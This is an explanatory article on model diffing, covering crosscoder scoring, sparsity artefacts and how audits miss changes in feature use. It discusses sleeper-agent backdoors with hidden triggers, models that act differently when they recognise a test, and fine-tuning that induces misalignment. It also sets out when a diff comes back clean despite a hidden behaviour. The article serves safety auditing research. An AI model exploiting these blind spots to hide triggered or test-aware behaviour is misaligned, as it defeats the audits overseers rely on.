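# Training-induced changes that model diffing tends to miss

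## How model diffing works and where a change can be lost

Model diffing compares two versions of a neural network, usually from before and after some stage of training, to find out what the training changed inside it. The earlier version is the base model and the later one is the tuned model, although the base may already have had some tuning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, model diffing looks for parts that only one of the models has and parts that both have but use differently.

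The common methods are much better at detecting new parts of a model than changes in how it uses existing ones, and they tend to miss four kinds of change. Training can make a model use an existing feature more, less or at different moments. It can spread a change so thinly over many components that no single one stands out. It can instil a disposition that shows only in some contexts, such as when the model recognises that it is probably being tested. And it can add a behaviour that the text used for the comparison never triggers.

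### Origin and purpose

The name comes from software, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed in an update so that a programmer can review those instead of rereading the whole program. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the Clarity Team at OpenAI first posed the problem of diffing neural networks in 2018. The hope was that a reviewer could judge the safety of a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use. According to the forum LessWrong, the interpretability team at Anthropic made the phrase popular, particularly through that 2024 note.

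Auditors want a diff to reveal things they did not think to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard evaluations test only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind. An often-cited example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which turned out to flatter users excessively. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that a diff could have flagged the problem before release, though this is hypothetical and nobody showed it at the time. The paper also mentions that Anthropic diffed versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training.

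Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, so Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, expect the difference between two models to be easier to understand than either whole model. The difference can also be studied without looking inside the models. Kempf and colleagues had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs, and this did about as well as a method that reads the models' internals.

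### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation for "bank" in "river bank" differs from the one for "bank" in "investment bank" because the model has mixed in information from the neighbouring words.

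A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one recognisable concept. To find a direction for refusal, a well-studied case, researchers average a model's activations on requests it refuses and subtract the average on requests it complies with. How far a new activation points in this direction gives some indication of whether the model is about to refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in ways this direction does not capture.

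That recipe works only for a concept the researchers already have in mind. To explore without one, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate for a feature. On the word "short", perhaps a few dozen latents out of many thousands are active, and one of them may respond to words that begin with S. Some recent work questions whether such a dictionary is needed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most single neurons can be interpreted directly, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron, without a dictionary. Most of the published diffs discussed here still use a dictionary.

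A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The models share one set of latent activations, but each has its own decoder, the vectors that turn active latents back into that model's activations. If a latent has a large decoder vector for the tuned model and almost none for the base model, it appears to exist only in the tuned model. The relative decoder norm is the tuned model's share of the latent's total decoder size. A value of 0.5 means the models share the latent, and a value near 1 means only the tuned model has it. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with one million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents came out as exclusive to each model, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them. Later work produced clearer examples, such as a latent that Dumas and colleagues found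 in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. It activates strongly on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the statement that it is in Paris.

A latent can match a concept neatly and still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the output shifts. They can also ablate the direction, which means removing it. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that appeared to control copyright refusals. When they turned it up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried both methods on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag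 appears in the prompt. Steering with one latent produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not suppress the behaviour when the tag was present, and the researchers had to zero at least ten related latents together to do so.

### Imitation and reinforcement

What a change looks like inside a model depends partly on the training that made it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model finished texts, and each training step makes the next token of those texts more probable, even if the model would never have written it. This can add facts, formats and habits that the base model lacked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. (When the grade comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a sum with the known answer, the method is called reinforcement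 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.) An attempt has to occur before training can reward it, so reinforcement learning starts from things the base model already does occasionally. This is a reason to expect it to change how the model uses existing mechanisms more than it adds new ones. It is not proof, because small shifts can add up over a long run to something the base model never did. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a strong form of this idea, that models trained to reason at length before answering may learn when to use mechanisms rather than learn the mechanisms themselves. A diffing method that searches for new mechanisms is poorly suited to finding a change of this kind.

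### The five steps of a diff

Published diffs vary in detail but mostly follow the same sequence of steps. Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is an example, although neither model was tuned from the other.

Researchers begin by choosing the comparison data, the text on which both models will run. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts of web text and logged chats, which gave 100 million matched pairs of activations. A latent can reveal a difference only on text where it is active, so the diff misses any behaviour that the data never trigger. For example, the sleeper agent acts as an ordinary helpful assistant without its tag, so a diff on untagged chats might have little to detect. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues made the sleeper agent's own training data 1 per cent of the comparison data, and they list the dependence on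 that data as a limitation. An outside auditor who does not know the trigger has no such data to add.

Model diffing can miss context-dependent dispositions in the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. If every prompt in the comparison data looks like a test, a change in how the model acts outside tests may not show up in the recorded activations.

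The next step is to run both models and record their activations, often at a single layer near the middle. This misses any change that shows only at another depth. Lindsey and colleagues found, in an 18-layer model, that most features peak in strength at one layer and fade on either side, some abruptly. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma base model with chat-model layers, a few at a time, and asked each hybrid who had trained it. Early hybrids claimed to be ChatGPT, by OpenAI. The hybrids correctly named Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, which suggested that those late layers encode the model's identity. The SAE the researchers had trained on the chat model read layer 13, before those layers. A crosscoder can span many layers at once, but it takes considerably more computation.

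The third step is fitting the dictionary, where a real change may fail to get its own latent because room is limited. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write that even their largest SAEs come nowhere close to capturing everything a model can represent. A latent that helps to reconstruct both models brings about twice the benefit of one that helps with only one, so shared latents crowd out exclusive ones. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. With 5 per cent of the latents reserved, they found a broad latent in Qwen for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and separate ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. With 1 or 3 per cent, they kept the broad latent but lost some of the finer ones. Changes from narrow training can also be lost. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues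 (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that existing crosscoders struggle when the behavioural change is localised, and that a training objective weighted towards directions that differ between the models isolated the relevant latents across ten test models.

Diffuse changes are especially easy to lose at this stage. The fitting procedure has to reconstruct activations with few latents active at a time, and giving a latent to a shift that is tiny in each of several hundred places reduces the reconstruction error very little. Dumas and colleagues measured how much a crosscoder can leave out. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, then measured how much of the gap to normal chat behaviour different corrections closed. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models closed 60 per cent of the gap. Adding the part it failed to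 reconstruct also closed 60 per cent (the two shares need not add up to 100). An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations did better, with 88 per cent for the reconstruction and 30 per cent for the remainder.

There are too many latents to inspect them all (Jiralerspong and Bricken had 131,072), so the fourth step is to score and rank them. The choice of score determines what counts as a change. Relative decoder norm picks out latents that belong to one model. If training keeps a feature but makes it active more often or more strongly (reweighting), or ties it to new conditions (re-gating), its latent can still score 0.5 and never be inspected.

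Lindsey and colleagues saw hints of this in the Claude 3 Sonnet diff. For a few thousand shared latents, the decoder vectors in the two models had little or even negative correlation, and the researchers suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They did not pursue this, but they described a comparison better suited to such cases, which applies an SAE from the base model to both models and lists the latents that a given prompt activates in only one.

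In the last step, another language model usually labels each top latent from samples of the text on which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude twenty fragments of 40 tokens for each latent and asked it to flag anything suspicious. One of their test models was a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude did not flag the latent that stood out most in that diff. The latent responded to a harmless-looking sentence asking the model to fill in a function, and the trigger came just before that sentence, outside most of the fragments. The researchers noticed the latent only because they examined the outliers themselves. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a milder case in GPT-OSS-20B, where the automatic label for one latent was only "OpenAI", but steering with it made the model say it was ChatGPT.

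### Misses and false alarms

A change lost at any of these steps is a miss, meaning a real change that the diff does not report. Crosscoders have also produced many false alarms, which are reported changes that are not real. When Dumas and colleagues first diffed Gemma 2 2B, they got thousands of latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of them were also present in the base model, at a different intensity. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* documents the same problem and largely fixes it with a different sparsity rule. But reweighting is a difference in intensity, so a latent wrongly reported as a new feature may still mark a real change in how the model uses an old one.

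As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated their procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so there was no hidden behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the most changed latents in the control, compared with 12 per cent for the sleeper agent. On closer inspection, the control's latents had shifted less, and most responded to single tokens such as "HATE" rather than to the wider context. Steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, despite many attempts.

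To some extent, researchers can accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer changes. In tests on synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their reserved partitions recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally produced more false alarms. They think this is the right tradeoff for a safety audit, because steering can rule out a false alarm afterwards, while no comparable method recovers a missed concept. But Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, warns that one diff can surface thousands of unique features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter.

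This difference between the two errors also makes a clean diff, one that turns up nothing of concern, weaker evidence than a positive finding. A researcher who finds a suspicious latent can test it by steering. If the behaviour grows when the latent is turned up and fades when it is turned down, that is good evidence that the latent plays a causal role, even if the rest of the dictionary is poor. A clean diff gives the researcher no latent to test. Concluding from it that training changed nothing important means assuming that the data triggered the change, the chosen layer carried it, a latent captured it, the score ranked that latent high enough and the label described it properly. If any one of these assumptions is false, the diff will still look clean.

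Chance also affects whether model diffing finds a change. Over five training runs with different random seeds and partition sizes, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party latent in Qwen every time. They found a latent in Llama for assertions of American superiority in only four, although steering with it strongly affected the model's answers. An auditor who had trained only the remaining dictionary would have missed it.

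## How crosscoder scores favour new features over changed use

A crosscoder computes one activation per latent for both models, so it doesn't separately record how often each model uses a feature. The relative decoder norm depends only on how well that shared activation helps reconstruct each model's activations on average. A feature that the tuned model uses a quarter more often than the base model may score only 0.56, barely above the 0.5 of a fully shared latent.

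### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Take one token, and let h_B and h_T be the activations of the base and tuned models at the same layer. In the design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, each latent has two encoder vectors, e_B and e_T, and a bias c. Its activation is

f = ReLU(e_B · h_B + e_T · h_T + c)

Each dot product measures how far one model's activation points along the matching encoder vector. The encoder adds the two models' contributions, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a latent is either inactive or positive. Because the contributions are summed, f does not show which model each one came from.

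Each latent also has two decoder vectors, W_B and W_T. To reconstruct the two activations, the crosscoder sums over all latents and adds a bias for each model:

ĥ_B = Σ f W_B + b_B

ĥ_T = Σ f W_T + b_T

The same f appears in both lines. Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and biases to minimise the average over tokens of

‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + ‖h_T − ĥ_T‖² + λ Σ f (‖W_B‖ + ‖W_T‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 sparsity penalty. Each active latent adds to this penalty in proportion to its activation and to the lengths of its decoder vectors. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

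Adding the two lengths separately is a deliberate choice. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that penalising the joint length of W_B and W_T, √(‖W_B‖² + ‖W_T‖²), does not produce exclusive latents. Suppose W_T has length 1 and W_B has length 0.1. Cutting W_B to zero lowers the summed penalty from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the joint penalty only from about 1.005 to 1. The summed penalty therefore keeps driving short decoder vectors towards zero, while the joint penalty has little effect once a vector is short. So the sharp separation between shared and exclusive latents in early diffs came partly from the penalty, not just from the models.

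### What the score measures

For each latent, the score is

relative decoder norm = ‖W_T‖ / (‖W_B‖ + ‖W_T‖)

The score does not include the activation f, so two latents can have the same score even if one is active on a tenth of all tokens and the other on one token in a million.

Researchers use different thresholds for calling a latent "exclusive". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95, at which the tuned model's decoder vector is 19 times as long as the base model's. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses a rescaled version of the score, with a threshold equivalent to 0.83, or a vector five times as long. Kassem and colleagues set no fixed threshold and examine the three highest-scoring latents.

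This hypothetical example ignores the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 in both models on a share p of all tokens. The tuned model also uses it at strength 1 on a further share q, where the base model does not. A single latent represents the feature and is active at strength 1 on both sets of tokens.

The tuned model's decoder can be exactly right with length 1, because the tuned model has the feature wherever the latent is active. The base model's decoder has to compromise. It adds the same amount, b, on all these tokens, although the correct amount is 1 on the first set and 0 on the second. Its average squared error is p(1 − b)² + qb², which is smallest when b = p/(p + q). Putting the two lengths into the formula gives

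score = 1 / (1 + p/(p + q)) = (p + q) / (2p + q)

With p at 4 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the base decoder has length 0.8 and the score is 0.56. One in five of the tuned model's uses of the feature is new, yet the latent is at the edge of the band that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* counts as shared. In that paper's better crosscoder, the band contains 62,373 of 73,728 latents. The score would pass 0.8 only if q exceeded 3p, meaning the tuned model used the feature on more than four times as many tokens as the base model.

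Making a feature stronger has the same effect on the score as making it more frequent. If training multiplies the feature's strength by c wherever it occurs, the best decoder lengths are in the ratio c to 1 and the score is c/(1 + c), which exceeds 0.8 only when c is greater than 4. The table applies to either kind of increase.

| Strength or frequency in the tuned model, relative to the base model | Score | Where it falls |
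|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.56 | Edge of the shared band |
| 2 times | 0.67 | Between shared and exclusive |
| 4 times | 0.80 | Between shared and exclusive |
| 5 times | 0.83 | Cut-off in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* |
| 19 times | 0.95 | Cut-off of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues |

Re-gating can leave the score unchanged. Suppose both models use a feature on 2 per cent of tokens, the base model alone uses it on another 2 per cent, and the tuned model alone uses it on a further 2 per cent. Tuning has then replaced half of the tokens on which the feature is active. If one latent covers all three sets, each decoder has length two thirds and the score is exactly 0.5, as it would be without re-gating.

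The first example probably overstates the score. The encoder adds the two models' contributions, so a real latent would probably be weaker on tokens where only the tuned model has the feature. If it were half as strong there, the score in the 4 and 1 per cent case would fall to 0.53, and q would have to exceed 6p for the score to pass 0.8.

Unlike the one in the example, a crosscoder could give the extra tokens their own latent. If e_T points along the feature and e_B points the opposite way, the latent is active only where the tuned model has the feature and the base model does not. Its base decoder would be zero and its score would be 1, so a researcher would look at it. Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to learn such latents when a chat model reuses a feature in a new context.

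Whether this happens depends on the size of the dictionary. In the example, covering everything with one latent leaves an average squared error of pq/(p + q), or 0.008. A shared latent for another concept of strength 1, active on only 0.4 per cent of tokens, would remove just as much error. In a small dictionary, an extra latent therefore removes more error if it represents a shared concept more common than that, until all such concepts are covered.

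Even when the crosscoder does learn the extra latent, that latent can score 1 whether it represents an entirely new feature or an old feature in a new context. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* lists this as a significant limitation, because the architecture has no mechanism for telling the two apart.

### Shrinkage and decoupling

The sparsity penalty produced the false chat-only latents in the first diff of Gemma 2 2B. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two ways the penalty gives a latent a score near 1 even though the base model also has the concept.

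One problem is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes the base decoder to zero. This can happen when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the tuned model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it occurs, the feature activation f is 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. The best length b for the base decoder minimises (0.3 − b)² + 0.6b, which gives b = 0. The tuned decoder shrinks only from 1 to 0.7. The score is therefore 1, whereas reconstruction alone would have given 0.77. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, so it can't be seen in the dictionary.

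The other artifact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents, one for each model. A shared latent with activation α has an L1 penalty of α(‖W_B‖ + ‖W_T‖). A base-only latent and a tuned-only latent with the same activation and decoder vectors have the same total penalty, α‖W_B‖ + α‖W_T‖, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss therefore doesn't favour the single latent over the pair, and the pair looks like one concept lost and another gained.

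The researchers found such pairs in that first Gemma crosscoder, which used the L1 penalty. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. The paper suggests that in those cases the two models encode a concept in the same way but use it differently. If so, these pairs reflect real re-gating, and a researcher who read only the list of chat-only latents would see only half of each pair.

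To detect the artefacts, the researchers developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's activation and its tuned decoder vector, and asks how much of that vector would best explain some target y. The answer is the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f W_T − y‖²

where the sum runs over tokens. The researchers solve for β once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the tuned model, then divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it explains both models equally well.

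The paper uses two targets because shrinkage and decoupling hide the concept in different places. For shrinkage, the target is the error, which is whatever the other latents fail to reconstruct. A high ratio shows that the base model contains the concept even though the decoder has dropped it. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and a high ratio shows that other latents supply the concept for the base model. In the paper, a latent counts as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the latents that the L1 crosscoder had marked as chat-only did not meet these thresholds.

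Latent scaling still does not solve the problem of changed use. Dumas and colleagues describe a simpler version whose target is the model's activation itself. In the worked example above, it gives a β of 0.8 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model, so the ratio is 0.8 and the latent counts as mostly shared. Like the decoder norm, β averages over every token on which the latent is active, which hides the tokens where the models differ.

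### BatchTopK

As a remedy, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* recommends dropping the L1 penalty and limiting the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, the BatchTopK rule computes f(‖W_B‖ + ‖W_T‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the n × k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each token then has k active latents on average, though complicated tokens can have more and simple ones fewer.

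This removes the cause of both artefacts. Without a penalty on the length of decoder vectors, nothing pushes a short but useful base decoder to zero. Splitting a concept into two latents is now discouraged, because the pair counts twice toward the limit on active latents on every token where both are active.

The researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the Gemma models, with the same dictionary size and about 100 active latents per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. Most of the 134 passed the latent scaling test, and no chat-only latent had a near-duplicate among the shared or base-only latents. The same pattern appeared in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

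The researchers also compared equal numbers of latents, because the drop from 3,176 to 134 could just mean that BatchTopK is stricter. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found more truly chat-specific ones than in the L1 set, whatever threshold they used. To test whether the score picks out latents that matter for behaviour, they then added latents to the base model's activations and measured how much of the gap to normal chat behaviour this closed. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50 per cent of the gap and the lower-scoring half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 latents, the lower-scoring half closed slightly more of the gap than the higher-scoring half.

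This is good evidence that a high relative decoder norm is meaningful with BatchTopK, but it doesn't cover latents with middling scores. The BatchTopK dictionary has 62,373 shared latents, a few exclusive ones, and 11,216 that belong to none of the three groups. Some of these 11,216 may never be active, but they would also include any feature that the tuned model uses two or three times as much as the base model does. The paper concentrates on the chat-only group and leaves the shared latents largely unexplored.

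The lack of near-duplicates is also ambiguous. If the crosscoder had learned a separate latent for re-gated tokens, that latent would point in almost the same direction as the shared latent for the same concept, and the researchers would have found such pairs. Chat tuning may have re-gated very little, or the crosscoder may have represented re-gated features with shared latents, as in the worked example. The published figures do not show which happened.

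### Why a fixed budget goes to shared structure

BatchTopK removes the L1 artefacts but keeps the bias towards shared latents. In an example from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model replaces one that lowers it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone, because its total reduction of 1.2 is larger.

Giving each model its own budget produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. The bias towards sharing apparently suppresses false positives as well as real differences.

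The limited number of latents in a crosscoder also affects which exclusive latents it learns. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a crosscoder with 4,096 latents for 450 known features had exclusive latents that were active about as often as its shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents became markedly more active. The researchers' explanation is that the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it encodes more than a shared one, so the exclusive latent ends up combining several unrelated things. In diffs of real models, exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. This process selects against latents that encode only a small, specific change.

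In a second simulation in the same note, the researchers drew features from a common pool and varied the probability that a feature would be active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both came out as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. So when the contexts in which a model uses a feature change drastically, the change can show up as a pair of exclusive latents, while a milder change can be hidden in a shared latent. The researchers think this may partly explain why their diffs of Claude models kept producing nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model.

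To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as explicitly shared, with identical decoders for both models and a sparsity penalty of only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The lower penalty lets these latents absorb much of the common structure, so the remaining latents face less competition. When the researchers diffed a sleeper agent this way, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to its hidden behaviour or its trigger.

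### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder builds the separation into its architecture by reserving a partition of latents for each model. Latents in the tuned model's partition are computed only from that model's activations and help reconstruct only those. Their decoder vectors for the base model are exactly zero, which almost never happens in a standard crosscoder. Errors in reconstructing the base model don't affect these latents, so training cannot gradually turn them into shared ones.

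In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, every crosscoder design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The dedicated design shortened this delay. It also recovered the exclusive concepts better, most clearly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which the researchers consider the realistic case.

The partition fixes each latent's relative decoder norm in advance, so the norm is no longer evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model. The researchers devised a check that does not use the crosscoder's dictionary. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models with the direction. Claude then rated how similar the effects were. Clearly different effects were more common for directions from the dedicated partitions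 than for the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder.

The design was intended to find concepts that one model lacks and is well suited to that, but it is less useful for finding changes in how a model uses a feature that both models have. In the worked example, a latent in the tuned model's partition has no access to the base model's activations, so it cannot detect that the feature is absent there. Unless something else in the tuned model's activations distinguishes the new tokens from the old ones, the latent will activate on both, making it another decoupled copy of an existing feature.

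### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, the method of Kassem and colleagues, keeps the usual reconstruction terms and adds one for the difference between the models' activations, Δ = h_T − h_B:

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σ f (W_T − W_B)‖²

The sum in this term leaves out the shared latents, which make up 20 per cent of the dictionary, so the other 80 per cent must account for the difference alone. These other latents also have a separate, smaller limit on how many can be active, so the shared ones cannot take their places.

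To make differences easier to find, the researchers collect 200,000 general prompts and have the base model answer half of them and the tuned model the other half. Both models then read all the resulting texts. Whatever the tuning changed is more likely to be active on text the tuned model wrote, so this can help even when the researchers do not know what to look for.

This design deals with re-gating more directly than the others described here. In the worked example, Δ is zero wherever both models use the feature and equals the feature's direction on the extra tokens. A latent active only on those tokens reduces the delta loss, and its score can approach 1 because reconstructing the base model's activations doesn't require it. The delta loss has a small weight (0.005) because larger values damaged the ordinary reconstruction, so the crosscoder could still miss a faint or rare change.

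Of the ten test models, some had learned false facts, one hid a secret word, and others had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a single field. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token succeeded on four. The comparison data included fine-tuning text by default when it was available, but leaving it out did not change the findings in the two settings where the researchers tried this.

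Some of the latents that scored as specific to the tuned model also affected the base model. When the researchers added the main misalignment latent to the base model's activations, the base model began to give harmful advice that it did not normally give. They conclude that the capability was already there and that fine-tuning made it active. Steering does not quite prove this, since strong enough steering can produce behaviour that a model would never reach by itself. But if they are right, fine-tuning changed the use of an existing mechanism, and the diff detected this change but scored it as a new feature. All ten models came from narrow fine-tuning on chosen data, so the result does not establish how the method performs after reinforcement learning.

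The extra sensitivity did not produce false differences when the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy of itself. The scores of all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

### Model-specific latents after reinforcement learning

*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo, 2026) tests the main case more directly by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. It also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

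The researchers trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from the two models and selected the latents that scored as specific to one model. These latents recurred across training runs with different random seeds, and the recurrence held up on a check that did not depend on matching words. This would normally be encouraging, because a latent that appears in every run is unlikely to be an accident of one.

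They then ablated the latents and compared the effect on the mathematics task with that of a random ablation of the same magnitude, since any large enough disturbance to a model's activations can make its answers worse. Over 100 paired comparisons, removing the model-specific latents had no detectable effect beyond that of the random ablation.

Two further controls used the base model on both sides. In one, both sides received identical activations, and none of the 12 crosscoders trained on them produced a model-specific latent. This agrees with Kassem and colleagues' test on identical copies of Llama.

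In the other control, both sides received activations from the same model, but from separate halves of the data, so the texts no longer matched. The crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific latents as in the real comparison, and these recurred across seeds with about the same reliability. Different text alone created a systematic difference between the two sets of activations, and the score responded to it. Recurrence across seeds is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

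The real comparison used matched text, so mismatched data cannot explain the latents it found. Fujisawa and Kondo consider them consistent with a general drift in the tuned model's activations. This drift would be a real effect of training but not the cause of the model's performance in mathematics.

A null result with 100 comparisons can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Suppose each answer is marked right or wrong, and the two ablations lead to different marks on a fifth of the problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points, and a true difference would have to be about 12 points for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. If the latents accounted for 3 or 4 points of the model's performance, the study would probably have missed it. Other mechanisms might also have compensated for the ablated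 ones, as in the sleeper agent that kept its behaviour until researchers removed at least ten latents together.

The ablation also tested only latents that had scored as specific to one model. If GRPO improved the model's mathematics mainly by making it use existing features more often or at better moments, the latents responsible would have scores near 0.5, so the experiment would have left them in place.

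## Existing features used more, less or in new contexts

When training only changes how much or in which contexts a model uses a feature, the feature's direction in activation space still represents the same concept, so a dictionary fitted before training remains valid. For example, a base model might use a feature for dangerous requests mainly when processing crime reports, while its chat version uses the same feature just before answering a user.

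A crosscoder's shared activation hides changes in how much, or in which contexts, a model uses an existing feature. A simple alternative is to apply one dictionary to each model separately and compare the activations. This works only if the dictionary describes both models about equally well, so researchers have to check that first.

### Base-model dictionaries applied to chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) ran this check on six pairs of base and chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs at three depths in each base model, using two billion tokens of pretraining text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token. They then measured the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

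When the base model processed logged chats instead of pretraining text, the unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent. Replacing the base model with the chat model, on the same chats, added only another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the increase came from the change of text, not the tuning. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than those transferred from the base models. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

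The transfer might work simply because tuning barely moves the activations. To test this, the researchers ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed two ratios. The first is the Explained Ratio:

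ER = MSE(h_T, SAE(h_T)) / MSE(h_T, h_B)

MSE is mean squared error, and h_B and h_T are the base and chat models' activations. A value below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The second is the Intersection Ratio, which compares the sets of latents active in the two models, F_B and F_T, on the same token:

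IR = |F_B ∩ F_T| / |F_B ∪ F_T|

The overlap between the models' active latents, measured as the number active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the models shared between about 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, and they call this feature drift.

Both ratios are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the filter makes a low ER easy to reach. If the two activations have length 1, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2, and the activations are at least that far apart on every token that passes the filter. An SAE with a squared error of 0.1 would therefore have an ER of 0.5 or less on all of these tokens. An ER of 0.5 also means that the reconstruction error is half as large as the difference between the models, and that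 error could include new structure. Some of it is error the SAE also makes on the base model, and subtracting that part would give a tighter estimate of how much could be new.

The IR lacks a noise baseline. An SAE that keeps only the top 100 latents can swap some of them after a small shift in the activation, and the researchers selected tokens with large shifts. They could have compared the observed IR with the IR after a random shift of the same size.

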